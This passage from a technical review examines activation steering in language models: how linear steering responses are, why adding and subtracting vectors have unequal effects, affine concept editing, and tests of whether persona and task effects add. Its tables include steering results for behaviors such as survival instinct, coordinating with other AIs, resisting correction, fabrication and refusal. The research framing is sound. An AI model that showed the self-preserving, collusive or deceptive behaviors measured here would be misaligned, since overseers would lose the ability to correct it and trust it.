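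They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with vectors for 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens for joy included "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for evil included "murderous" and "deadly". On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of zero, as predicted, and leveled off at large strengths.

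The sigmoid prediction held up less well, and they called it "more often true than false". For each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another language model judged whether each answer expressed the concept. The curves were messier for difficult concepts such as lying and for steering at early layers. Some answers degenerated because a punctuation mark became the most likely token. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again, because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise.

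The judge also accepted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence, so the curves can keep rising after the text has become unusable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored coherence and relevance separately from trait expression, at strengths from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased, while trait expression rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength, and then fell. For most personas, stronger steering lowered the trait score on balance. A minority of traits, mostly style or formatting, benefited from it.

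### Prompts and vectors that add in log-odds

Under the first-order approximation, a vector's effect can depend on the prompt because the gradient does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested the stronger claim that a vector adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt.

They start from Bayes' rule, which is a sum when written in log-odds. The log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence that the model should adopt a persona, and steering changes how plausible the persona was to begin with. If the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation, $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, then adding $\alpha v$ raises them by $\alpha\,w\cdot v$ for every $h$. For a prompt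 with $N$ examples, this gives

$$\text{log-odds} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering strength, $\gamma$ sets the effect of the examples, and $\kappa$ is an exponent below 1, so each new example adds less than the one before.

Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because $\sqrt{16} = 4$. A vector that adds 2 reduces this to 4 examples, and one that subtracts 2 raises it to 36.

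For the main experiment, Bigelow and colleagues used five personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples answered in character. The researchers steered the model with a difference-of-means vector at 33 strengths from −10 to 10 and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the persona.

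They then fitted the four numbers in the formula to the average probabilities and predicted the results at strengths left out of the fit. They did this only for strengths at which the response was still rising. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities as follows:

| Model and task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 |
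| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits the model already favors, such as interest in science | 0.87 |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because with many examples in the prompt the probability is close to its ceiling at almost every strength, and many S-shaped formulas would fit that part of the data. A harder test is to predict how many examples the model needs to reach even odds at each strength, since the probability changes fastest there. The correlations for this test were 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen and 0.97 in Gemma, which is good evidence that the two effects nearly add in log-odds. A direct test would add a product of strength and examples to the formula and check whether its coefficient is close to zero.

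Both interventions push toward the same behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the vectors for two different behaviors add. It also averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in Phi-4-mini it had no clear effect.

The formula fails at large strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sigmoid held from −3 to 3 for the first three personas but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50 percent even with long prompts. The persona would agree with half of the statements, so a model that always answered "Yes" would also score 50 percent. A score near 50 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was undecided on each question.

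### Measuring the linear range

Bigelow and colleagues measured a linear range in log-odds. Other experiments have looked for one in the activations, with results that at first seem to conflict.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) added small disturbances around a single token and tracked their size through the layers. The size at each layer was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. An exponent of 1 means exact proportionality, so doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled its later size. However, the test measures only size, and a disturbance could grow in proportion while its direction changes.

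Other researchers have found plateaus, regions in which small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at layer 2 toward a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect, but larger ones left the plateau and had much stronger effects. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found similar regions by moving gradually from the activation for one prompt to the activation for another. The output barely changed except at a boundary between the two, where it changed sharply. These boundaries were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models.

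The two kinds of results are compatible. A smooth response is close to linear over a small enough distance, and inside a plateau its slope is very low. A slope measured there would badly underestimate the effect of a vector long enough to leave the plateau. The first-order approximation can therefore be accurate for tiny vectors but of little use for predicting the effects of steering.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mixed pairs of directions. If the response depended only on the overall size of the push, an equal mixture would leave the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. Mixtures of difference-of-means vectors had to go slightly further, by about 6 percent for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, an estimate from the fitted curve. Mixtures of random directions did not need this extra distance.

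First-order predictions can also work for changes large enough to alter the output. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) made small random changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. When a change altered the model's top token, the first-order prediction gave the correct new token 89.7 percent of the time, and the agreement fell as the changes grew. This suggests that the range where first-order predictions work isn't always tiny, but a steering vector is a larger and more deliberate change than random noise spread over the weights.

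How quickly linearity fails may depend more on the model than on the behavior. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how sharply the negative log probability of a desired token curves as the steering vector changes. The slopes of the later layers largely determined this curvature, whatever the target behavior. However, part of the curvature comes from measuring log probabilities, because the softmax makes them curve even when the logits are exactly linear.

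### Strengths used in practice

The strengths researchers use are hard to compare with these ranges because the units differ. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), reducing flattery in a Gemma model required strengths of 1,000 to 2,000, while in a Qwen model 200 was a moderate strength and some vectors degraded the text at 500.

One remedy is to state the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this and tests strengths from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures a model's local sensitivity with random vectors only 1 percent as long as the activation. The smallest nonzero strength in the first study is therefore ten times the length used in the second, and the largest is a hundred times that length. If the squared term that a first-order approximation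 ignores were 1 percent of the linear effect at the shortest length, it would be 10 percent at ten times that length and 100 percent at a hundred times. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation also changes the activation's direction substantially, rotating it by 45 degrees.

Even relative lengths may not have the same effect at every layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the size of the push at a given strength setting was proportional to the typical length of the activations at that layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, this length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same settings therefore produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

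Lucas Pinto, an independent researcher, measured whole response curves instead of single strengths. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered the same models in ordinary chat and as agents, which had tools and worked over several turns. He estimated the strength at which each vector had half of its full effect:

| Model | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
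| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

If the effect were proportional to strength in both settings, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect would be the same at every strength. It changed in four of the five testable cases. The ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 across strengths in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10 down to 0.84 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, the same vector therefore seemed far more effective in the agent than in chat at one strength, and less effective at another.

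Tests of two vectors can mislead in the same way if they use only one strength. If a behavior has baseline log-odds of −4 and each vector adds exactly 3, the interaction term in probability is +36 percentage points. Doubling both strengths changes it to −74 points, although the effects still add exactly in log-odds.

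## Adding a direction versus subtracting it

Adding a steering vector and then subtracting it at the same layer restores the original activation exactly. It is less obvious that subtracting the vector from an untouched activation weakens a behavior as much as adding it strengthens the behavior. Setting $b = -a$ in the interaction term gives

$$I = 2g(h) - g(h+a) - g(h-a)$$

This is zero only if the two effects are equal and opposite, as they would be in a linear response. For a smooth $g$, the leading term is $-a^\top H a$, so comparing addition with subtraction measures how much the response curves along the vector.

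### The same vector with both signs

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite. They appended each answer's letter to the question and averaged the difference between the activations at the two letters. They added or subtracted the vector in Llama 2 13B Chat and recorded the average probability, over 50 new questions, of the answer that shows the behavior. The last two columns give the change in log-odds, calculated from these averages.

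| Behavior | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Change from subtracting | Change from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20% | 22% | 39% | −0.12 | +0.82 |
| Accepting correction | 45% | 57% | 83% | −0.48 | +1.30 |
| Making up facts | 42% | 54% | 78% | −0.48 | +1.11 |
| Preferring rewards now | 44% | 49% | 66% | −0.20 | +0.70 |
| Survival instinct | 28% | 35% | 63% | −0.33 | +1.15 |
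| Sycophancy | 56% | 63% | 60% | −0.29 | −0.13 |

For the first five behaviors, adding the vector changed the log-odds two to seven times as much as subtracting it. Subtracting a seventh vector, for refusal, changed the log-odds more than adding it did.

Adding the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy, and so did subtracting it. If the response were linear, reversing the vector would have reversed the effect. Panickssery and colleagues saw a similar pattern in free answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, which GPT-4 rated on a ten-point scale. The score for coordinating with other AIs rose from 0.26 to 0.94 when they added the vector for that behavior, and to 0.58 when they subtracted it. These changes are small enough to be noise.

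Some vectors consistently work backward. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detects the concept well but produces its opposite when added. The response could still be linear, with a negative slope. The remedy is to flip the sign, which made an existing steering method up to 138 percent more effective.

Addition also had the larger effect in a newer experiment on gambling outcomes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered a Gemma model along a direction for whether a gain or loss was final ("realized") or only on paper. The model labeled 14.0 percent of outcomes as realized without steering, 19.8 percent at a strength of +100, and 12.0 percent at −100. But its accuracy was near chance at every strength, and a duplicated instruction in the prompts makes the result less reliable.

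### Floors and ceilings

The simplest explanation for an asymmetry is that the behavior can't increase or can't decrease much further. For example, if a model's responses are already calm, steering can't make them much calmer.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this range of starting points with vectors for ten personality traits. It used the persona-vector method of Chen and colleagues (2025), which takes the mean activations for responses to prompts that elicit a trait and subtracts the mean for responses to prompts that suppress it. GPT-4.1-mini scored the steered answers from 0 to 100.

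| Trait | Strength −1 | Unsteered | Strength +1 | Change from subtracting | Change from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | −41.3 | +0.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | −24.6 | +0.2 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | −19.0 | +5.1 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | −21.0 | +25.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | −23.9 | +18.1 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | −22.2 | +39.6 |
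| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | −21.3 | +15.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | −6.4 | +32.6 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | −2.9 | +4.9 |

Traits that start high respond mainly to subtraction, while "nervous", which starts low, responds mainly to addition. The tenth trait, "careless", rose from 2.8 to 83.8 when Feng and colleagues added its vector. The two effects are closer in size for traits that start near the middle of the scale, except for "outgoing".

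Feng and colleagues also had the steered models complete a personality questionnaire. They report correlations above 0.9 between steering strength and score for most traits, and call the relationship strongly linear. But a correlation that high is possible even when adding and subtracting the vector have very unequal effects. In the first test, the "nervous" scores at strengths −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 with strength, although adding the vector once moved the score five times as far as subtracting it.

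Ceilings are common because training gives chat models strong default behaviors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits at positive strengths. In Qwen3-8B, all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, already scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering. Adding the vectors for these traits raised their scores by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 21.4 points for 19 general traits such as sarcasm and optimism.

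The steering direction with the higher success rate can be the one that changes the model's output less. *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) steered sentiment with a learned control signal instead of a fixed vector. Steering succeeded 98 percent of the time for positive text and 88 percent for negative text. Without steering, the model gave "Good" a probability of 91.4 percent and "Bad" only 3.3 percent, so the negative signal had to change the probabilities far more.

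Limited room may not fully explain the asymmetry, because it can also appear when a behavior starts near 50 percent. In Llama 2, the preference for immediate rewards started at 49 percent, but adding the direction raised it by 17 points and subtracting it lowered it by only 5. This isn't conclusive, because an average of 49 percent can combine questions near 0 with questions near 100. A better test would use only questions on which the model starts near 50 percent and measure both effects in log-odds.

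*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) also provides evidence against this explanation. It used a vector pointing from descriptions of calm seas to descriptions of storms. Adding the vector to the continuation of a calm passage easily produced a storm, but subtracting it from the continuation of a stormy passage was less effective at producing calm. Each passage started at the opposite end of the scale from where it was being steered, so both had plenty of room to move.

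*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found an even larger asymmetry with prompts instead of vectors. Grok 4.1 Fast had no detectable preference between saving men and saving women. Telling it that it identified as male changed nothing, while telling it that it identified as female made it favor women in 99 percent of cases.

### Features that can be absent but not negative

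The number of times a text mentions dogs can't fall below zero. If a model represents a behavior with a feature that also has a minimum of zero, subtracting the behavior's vector would weaken the behavior until the feature reaches zero. Subtracting more would produce an activation unlike those the model had in training, and there would be no reason to expect the opposite behavior.

The Llama 2 experiments contain a partial test of this idea. Panickssery and colleagues repeated the steering with system prompts that told the model to show a behavior or its opposite. These were the results for survival instinct:

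| System prompt | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the behavior | 29% | 52% | 78% |
| None | 28% | 35% | 63% |
| Show the opposite | 28% | 26% | 54% |

Adding the vector raised the log-odds by 1.19, 1.15 and 1.21, so its effect and the prompt's were almost exactly additive. Subtracting it brought all three probabilities to about 28 percent, as if the subtraction had removed whatever the prompt contributed and nothing more. The lower bound of the probability scale can't explain this floor, because 28 percent is well above zero.

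The preference for immediate rewards followed a similar pattern, with subtraction lowering its probabilities from 81, 49 and 43 percent to 48, 44 and 41 percent. Accepting correction didn't follow this pattern, since its probabilities still ranged from 32 to 54 percent after subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues tested only one negative strength with these prompts. Stronger subtraction would help show whether the feature has reached zero, because the probability should stay near 28 percent if it has and keep falling if it hasn't.

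Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, usually with weights that are zero or positive. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature for checking an answer from several perspectives while R1-Llama-8B solved competition math problems, and the number of such checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. Because the experiment subtracted the feature at every step, whether or not it was active, the drop doesn't show what happens when the feature's weight goes below zero. Comparing steps where the feature is active with steps where it isn't could show this.

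### The choice of negative examples

The effect of subtracting a direction also depends on the negative examples used in the difference of means. In some studies these examples lack the behavior, while in others, including Panickssery and colleagues', they express its opposite.

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, with its lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose each letter is four times as likely after a context from its own group as after any other context, and we want a vector for lowercase. The negative contexts could all be uppercase, or half uppercase and half Greek. Subtracting the vector once at strength 1 multiplies the letters' relative probabilities as follows:

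| Letters | Uppercase negatives | Mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | ¼ | ¼ |
| Uppercase | 4 | 2 |
| Greek | 1 | 2 |

Subtracting a lowercase vector promotes uppercase letters if its negative examples were uppercase, but promotes everything except lowercase equally if they were mixed. Adding either vector multiplies the relative probability of lowercase letters by four, so you could easily miss the difference if you only tested addition.

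Using opposite examples can also cause an asymmetry, because ordinary activations may not lie midway between the averages for the behavior and its opposite. Suppose that activations along the vector average 4 for the behavior, 0 for its opposite and 1 for ordinary prompts. The vector then has length 4. Adding it moves an ordinary activation to 5, which is 1 past the behavior's average, while subtracting it moves the activation to −3, which is 3 past the opposite's average. An experimenter can check for this by measuring where ordinary prompts fall between the two averages. If their position causes the asymmetry, the asymmetry should reverse when ordinary activations lie closer to the behavior than to its opposite.

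Feng and colleagues found that vectors for opposing traits, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", have strongly negative cosine similarities. This suggests that the two traits lie in opposite directions from a neutral point, but the negative values come partly from how the vectors are computed. A prompt that suppresses outgoing behavior probably resembles one that elicits solitary behavior, so both vectors come from nearly the same contrast with the two sides swapped. Measuring each trait against neutral answers would remove this dependence.

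Fitting a direction by regression avoids the need to choose negative examples. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. For each trait, they fitted a direction that predicts the trait's score from the activations. To test the extraversion direction, they steered the model with it at strengths between −0.4 and 0.4 and gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements, asking it to pick the five that best described it.

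As its strength increased, the best vector moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted statements, but the shifts came at unevenly spaced strengths. The uneven spacing may only reflect how attractive the individual statements were. When the prompt described an extraverted character, neither adding nor subtracting the vector had any effect, so the choice of negative examples can't explain every failure of subtraction.

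### The cost to general ability

Subtracting a vector can also hurt a model's performance more than adding it. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, with two possible answers per question. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 63 percent. That probability was between 62 and 65 percent when they added the vector for each of the six behaviors in the first table, and between 57 and 61 percent when they subtracted it.

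Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't significantly affect MMLU scores. Still, scores were lower for all six vectors when they were subtracted, and a loss of 2 to 6 points is substantial on a test where guessing gives 50 percent. The six results aren't independent evidence, however, since the vectors may share a component that causes the loss.

If accuracy responds linearly to a steering vector, reversing a vector that produces a small gain should produce a loss of the same size. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that some weak positive steering improved the MMLU accuracy of Gemma-2-2B-it. Reversing those vectors turned some gains into losses, which fits a linear response if the losses match the gains in size. In the other cases, reversal only removed the gain, which does not fit a linear response.

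In theory, adding and subtracting a direction at small strengths should raise cross-entropy on ordinary text equally, because the increase is approximately quadratic in strength. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, on Wikipedia text while subtracting a direction for fabrication. Perplexity rose from 4.81 without steering to 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 at strengths of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, which correspond to increases in cross-entropy of 0.08, 0.41 and 1.06. Doubling the strength multiplied the increase in cross-entropy by about 5, and tripling it by about 13, whereas a quadratic rule gives 4 and 9. Adding the directions at large strengths also raised perplexity sharply, while random vectors left it almost unchanged.

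A vector may contain useful content that has little to do with the behavior. *Personality Vector (2025)* found evidence of this using differences in model weights instead of activations. Subtracting the difference for a high level of a trait lowered that trait, as intended, but the model also began to say that it was an AI without feelings. The weight differences for all traits overlapped, probably because each also contained general conversational ability.

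### Subtraction, projection and affine editing

A fixed subtraction takes the same amount from every activation, however much of the behavior is present. Projection instead removes the activation's whole component along the vector $r$:

$$h' = h - \text{proj}_r(h), \qquad \text{proj}_r(h) = \frac{r\cdot h}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) argues for using projection rather than a uniform shift to reduce bias, because a uniform shift overcorrects some inputs and undercorrects others.

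But projection treats zero as the neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is often wrong, since typical activations are far from zero and most behaviors are present to some degree by default. Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves the component to a chosen reference point. If $\mu_0$ is the mean activation without the behavior and $r$ is the difference of means, the edit is

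$$h' = h - \text{proj}_r(h) + \text{proj}_r(\mu_0) + \alpha r$$

The component has its average value without the behavior when $\alpha$ is 0, and its average value with the behavior when $\alpha$ is 1.

Suppose the first of two numbers measures cheerfulness and the second the topic. Neutral answers average (6, 2) and cheerful ones average (10, 2), so $r$ = (4, 0). Here is what each operation does to a fairly neutral activation and a cheerful one:

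| Operation | Starting from (5, 3) | Starting from (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract $r$ | (1, 3) | (5, 1) |
| Project out $r$ | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 0$ | (6, 3) | (6, 1) |
| Affine edit, $\alpha = 1$ | (10, 3) | (10, 1) |

Subtraction works well for the cheerful activation but pushes the neutral one far below the neutral average of 6. Projection makes the two equally cheerful, but even further below that average. Only the affine edit with $\alpha = 0$ gives both a neutral amount of cheerfulness. All three operations leave the topic unchanged. Inducing a behavior and removing it are therefore different operations, including for refusal.

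Comparing subtraction with an affine edit would also help explain why a subtraction failed. If it failed because it pushed activations out of their usual range, an affine edit to the neutral average should remove the behavior with less damage. If the behavior was already at its minimum, neither will change it much.

Subtracting two fixed vectors to remove two behaviors gives the same activation in either order. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models (2026)* proves, under certain assumptions, that subtracting one trait's vector can suppress that trait while preserving another. When the two traits' vectors point in partly opposite directions, a range of subtraction strengths achieves this.

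The result of projecting out two directions generally depends on the order, unless the directions are perpendicular. Take the activation (5, 5) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out (1, 0) first gives (0, 5), and then projecting out (0.6, 0.8) gives (−2.4, 1.8), which has a new component along the first direction. The reverse order gives (0, −0.6).

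## Persona plus task: an additivity test with four prompts

A prompt such as "As Warren Buffett, comment on universal basic income" sets both a persona and a task. Xu used such prompts to measure the interaction term in the model's own activations, so the main experiment involves no steering vectors.

### Four prompts and one substitution

Each pair of a persona and a task needs four prompts:

| | Default task | New task |
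|---|---|---|
| Default persona | A thoughtful person advises someone facing a difficult decision | A thoughtful person comments on universal basic income |
| New persona | Warren Buffett advises someone facing a difficult decision | Warren Buffett comments on universal basic income |

Even the prompt with neither change contains a persona and a task, so every effect is relative to these bland defaults. Write $h_{00}$ for the activation with both defaults, $h_{X0}$ with only the new persona, $h_{0Y}$ with only the new task, and $h_{XY}$ with both. If the two effects add, the activation for the full prompt should be

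$$\hat{h} = h_{00} + (h_{X0} - h_{00}) + (h_{0Y} - h_{00}) = h_{X0} + h_{0Y} - h_{00}$$

This is the parallelogram from word analogies again, and $h_{XY} - \hat{h}$ is the interaction term.

Xu ran the full prompt and replaced $h_{XY}$ with $\hat{h}$ at one layer and one token, either the last token of the prompt or one of the first two of the answer. Xu then compared the model's predictions over ten consecutive answer tokens with its predictions without the replacement. Both runs used the same ten tokens, generated by the unmodified model, so that an early difference in word choice couldn't change the text on which later predictions were based.

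The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of token $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability after the substitution, then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose a model normally answers "yes" with 90 percent probability and "no" with 10 percent. A KL of 0.033 would mean that "yes" falls to about 81 percent. At 0.371 it falls to 50 percent, and at 1.371 to 15 percent.

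### How close the sum comes

The smaller set of prompts combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks. The larger set combined eight personas, such as an engineer, a counselor and a chef, each described at some length, with six tasks. These are the median KL values:

| Model | Pairs | Layer | Last prompt token | First answer token | Second answer token |
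|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| | | 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| | | 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| | | 18 | 1.371 | | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48 | 10 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| | | 14 | 0.229 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| | | 18 | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 12 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| | | 11 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| | | 15 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
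| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 48 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| | | 15 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| | | 20 | 0.198 | 0.231 | 0.279 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 12 | 9 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| | | 14 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| | | 20 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.040 |

In early and middle layers, replacing the real activation with the sum barely changes the predictions. Xu concludes that persona and task combine approximately additively in these layers, around the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins. This result doesn't depend on a few convenient pairs. In the larger set, the median KL at layer 14 of Gemma was between 0.14 and 0.39 for most personas.

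The low KL values in early layers are weaker evidence for additivity than they appear, because the persona and the task are still written in the prompt. Later layers can recover both from other tokens and compensate for a wrong activation at one token. This would also make KL rise with depth, since a substitution at layer 18 leaves fewer layers to correct it. A control would be to substitute an activation that leaves out one of the two effects. If that also gives a KL near zero, the low KL for the sum is little evidence that the effects add. Xu does not report KL for this control.

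The directions of the effects are also inconclusive. At layer 14 of Gemma, the median cosine between the joint effect $h_{XY} - h_{00}$ and the sum of the separate effects was 0.874 at the last prompt token, 0.935 at the first answer token and 0.898 at the second. With the larger set of prompts, the cosine at the last prompt token was 0.818. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, it was 0.862 at layer 7.

A cosine of 0.874 means that the interaction term is at least 49 percent as long as the joint effect. A sum can also have a high cosine with the real activation when one of its parts is missing from that activation. In the larger set, the persona and task effects had a cosine of only 0.171 with each other. If they were equally long and the full prompt produced only the task's effect, the cosine with the sum would still be 0.77. If the task's effect were twice as long as the persona's, the cosine would be 0.91,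 higher than the 0.818 that Xu measured.

Xu, the sole author, tested models of at most 3 billion parameters on single-turn English prompts. The tests used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token, so the results don't cover the less likely answers that sampling would produce.

### Other tests of two factors

There doesn't seem to be a replication yet, but several experiments from 2026 have a similar design. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, also used four prompts: the original, the original followed by "Let's think step by step", the original written twice, and both changes together. They recorded the log probabilities that many models gave to a fixed set of responses, and found that the shift from both changes together was approximately the sum of the shifts from each alone.

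Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, applied the same idea to agents. They added components to the software around a model, such as a step that retrieves relevant history or makes the model reason before acting. For each version, they recorded the log probabilities of actions from existing runs. On the τ-bench benchmark, the joint effect of two components had a median cosine of 0.90 with the sum of their separate effects and was 98 percent as long. The median cosine fell to 0.81 on software repair and 0.63 on a text game.

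Some pairs of components were much closer to additive than others. For retrieval and planning, the interaction term was 25 percent as long as the joint effect. For planning and reasoning, the joint effect was only 74 percent as long as the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because both components make the model think before it acts, so the second adds less.

Interaction terms can be real but small. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested whether the log probability of a correct answer is the sum of a fact term and a task term. The interaction between fact and task was statistically significant at every stage of training, but in one test it accounted for only 2.3 percent of the variance. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) split activations into a task part and a token part. The split was broadly accurate, but two experiments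 found significant departures in late layers, consistent with the rise with depth that Xu saw.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, show how an interaction can arise inside a model. They gave five models the same facts about which points in a small network connect, and asked either whether a path leads from A to C through B or whether A connects to C directly. They nudged individual attention heads and measured the response in later ones. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on another head changed sign, from −0.0145 to 0.0010.

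A persona vector can have different effects under different tasks if the task changes how later heads respond to the vector. This matters more in some models than in others. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response using slopes either measured under the current task or averaged over two tasks. Compared with the averaged slopes, the current task's slopes cut the squared error by 53.6 percent in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0 percent in Qwen3-14B.

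### A check that can't tell addition from removal

A low KL over ten tokens doesn't guarantee that the persona comes through in the answer, so Xu also looked for words typical of each persona. The engineer's list included "single point of failure" and "redundancy", and the counselor's included "feel heard". Xu chose the words from the persona descriptions before running the experiment. Gemma then wrote 80 tokens for each of 24 pairs, with any substitution made at the last prompt token in layer 14.

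| Condition | Answers with a persona word | Mean number of different persona words |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, unmodified | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 1.21 |
| Full prompt, sum substituted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 0.92 |
| Full prompt, persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 0.96 |
| Task alone, no persona text | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 0.08 |

Xu takes the second row as a sign that the sum preserves the persona, but subtracting the persona's effect preserves it just as well. The check therefore can't distinguish a correct activation from one with the persona removed. As long as the persona text stays in the prompt, the activation at this one token hardly affects whether persona words appear. The word lists do detect the persona, since almost none of their words appear in the last row, where the prompt lacks the persona text.

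### Taking the persona text away

The harder test is whether the sum can replace the persona text. Xu gave Gemma the prompt with the default persona and the new task, and wrote $\hat{h}$ over the activation at the last prompt token. In this prompt the original activation is $h_{0Y}$, so the substitution is the same as adding the persona's effect to it:

$$\hat{h} = h_{0Y} + (h_{X0} - h_{00})$$

This is ordinary steering with a persona vector, applied at one token with a strength of 1. Xu measured how far the predictions remained from those of the full prompt.

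| Activation at the last prompt token | Median KL from the full prompt |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.05 |
| Sum at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Real activation from the full prompt at layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Sum at layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Sum at five layers from 10 to 18 | 2.82 |
| Sum at seven layers from 10 to 22 | 3.04 |
| Sum at nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

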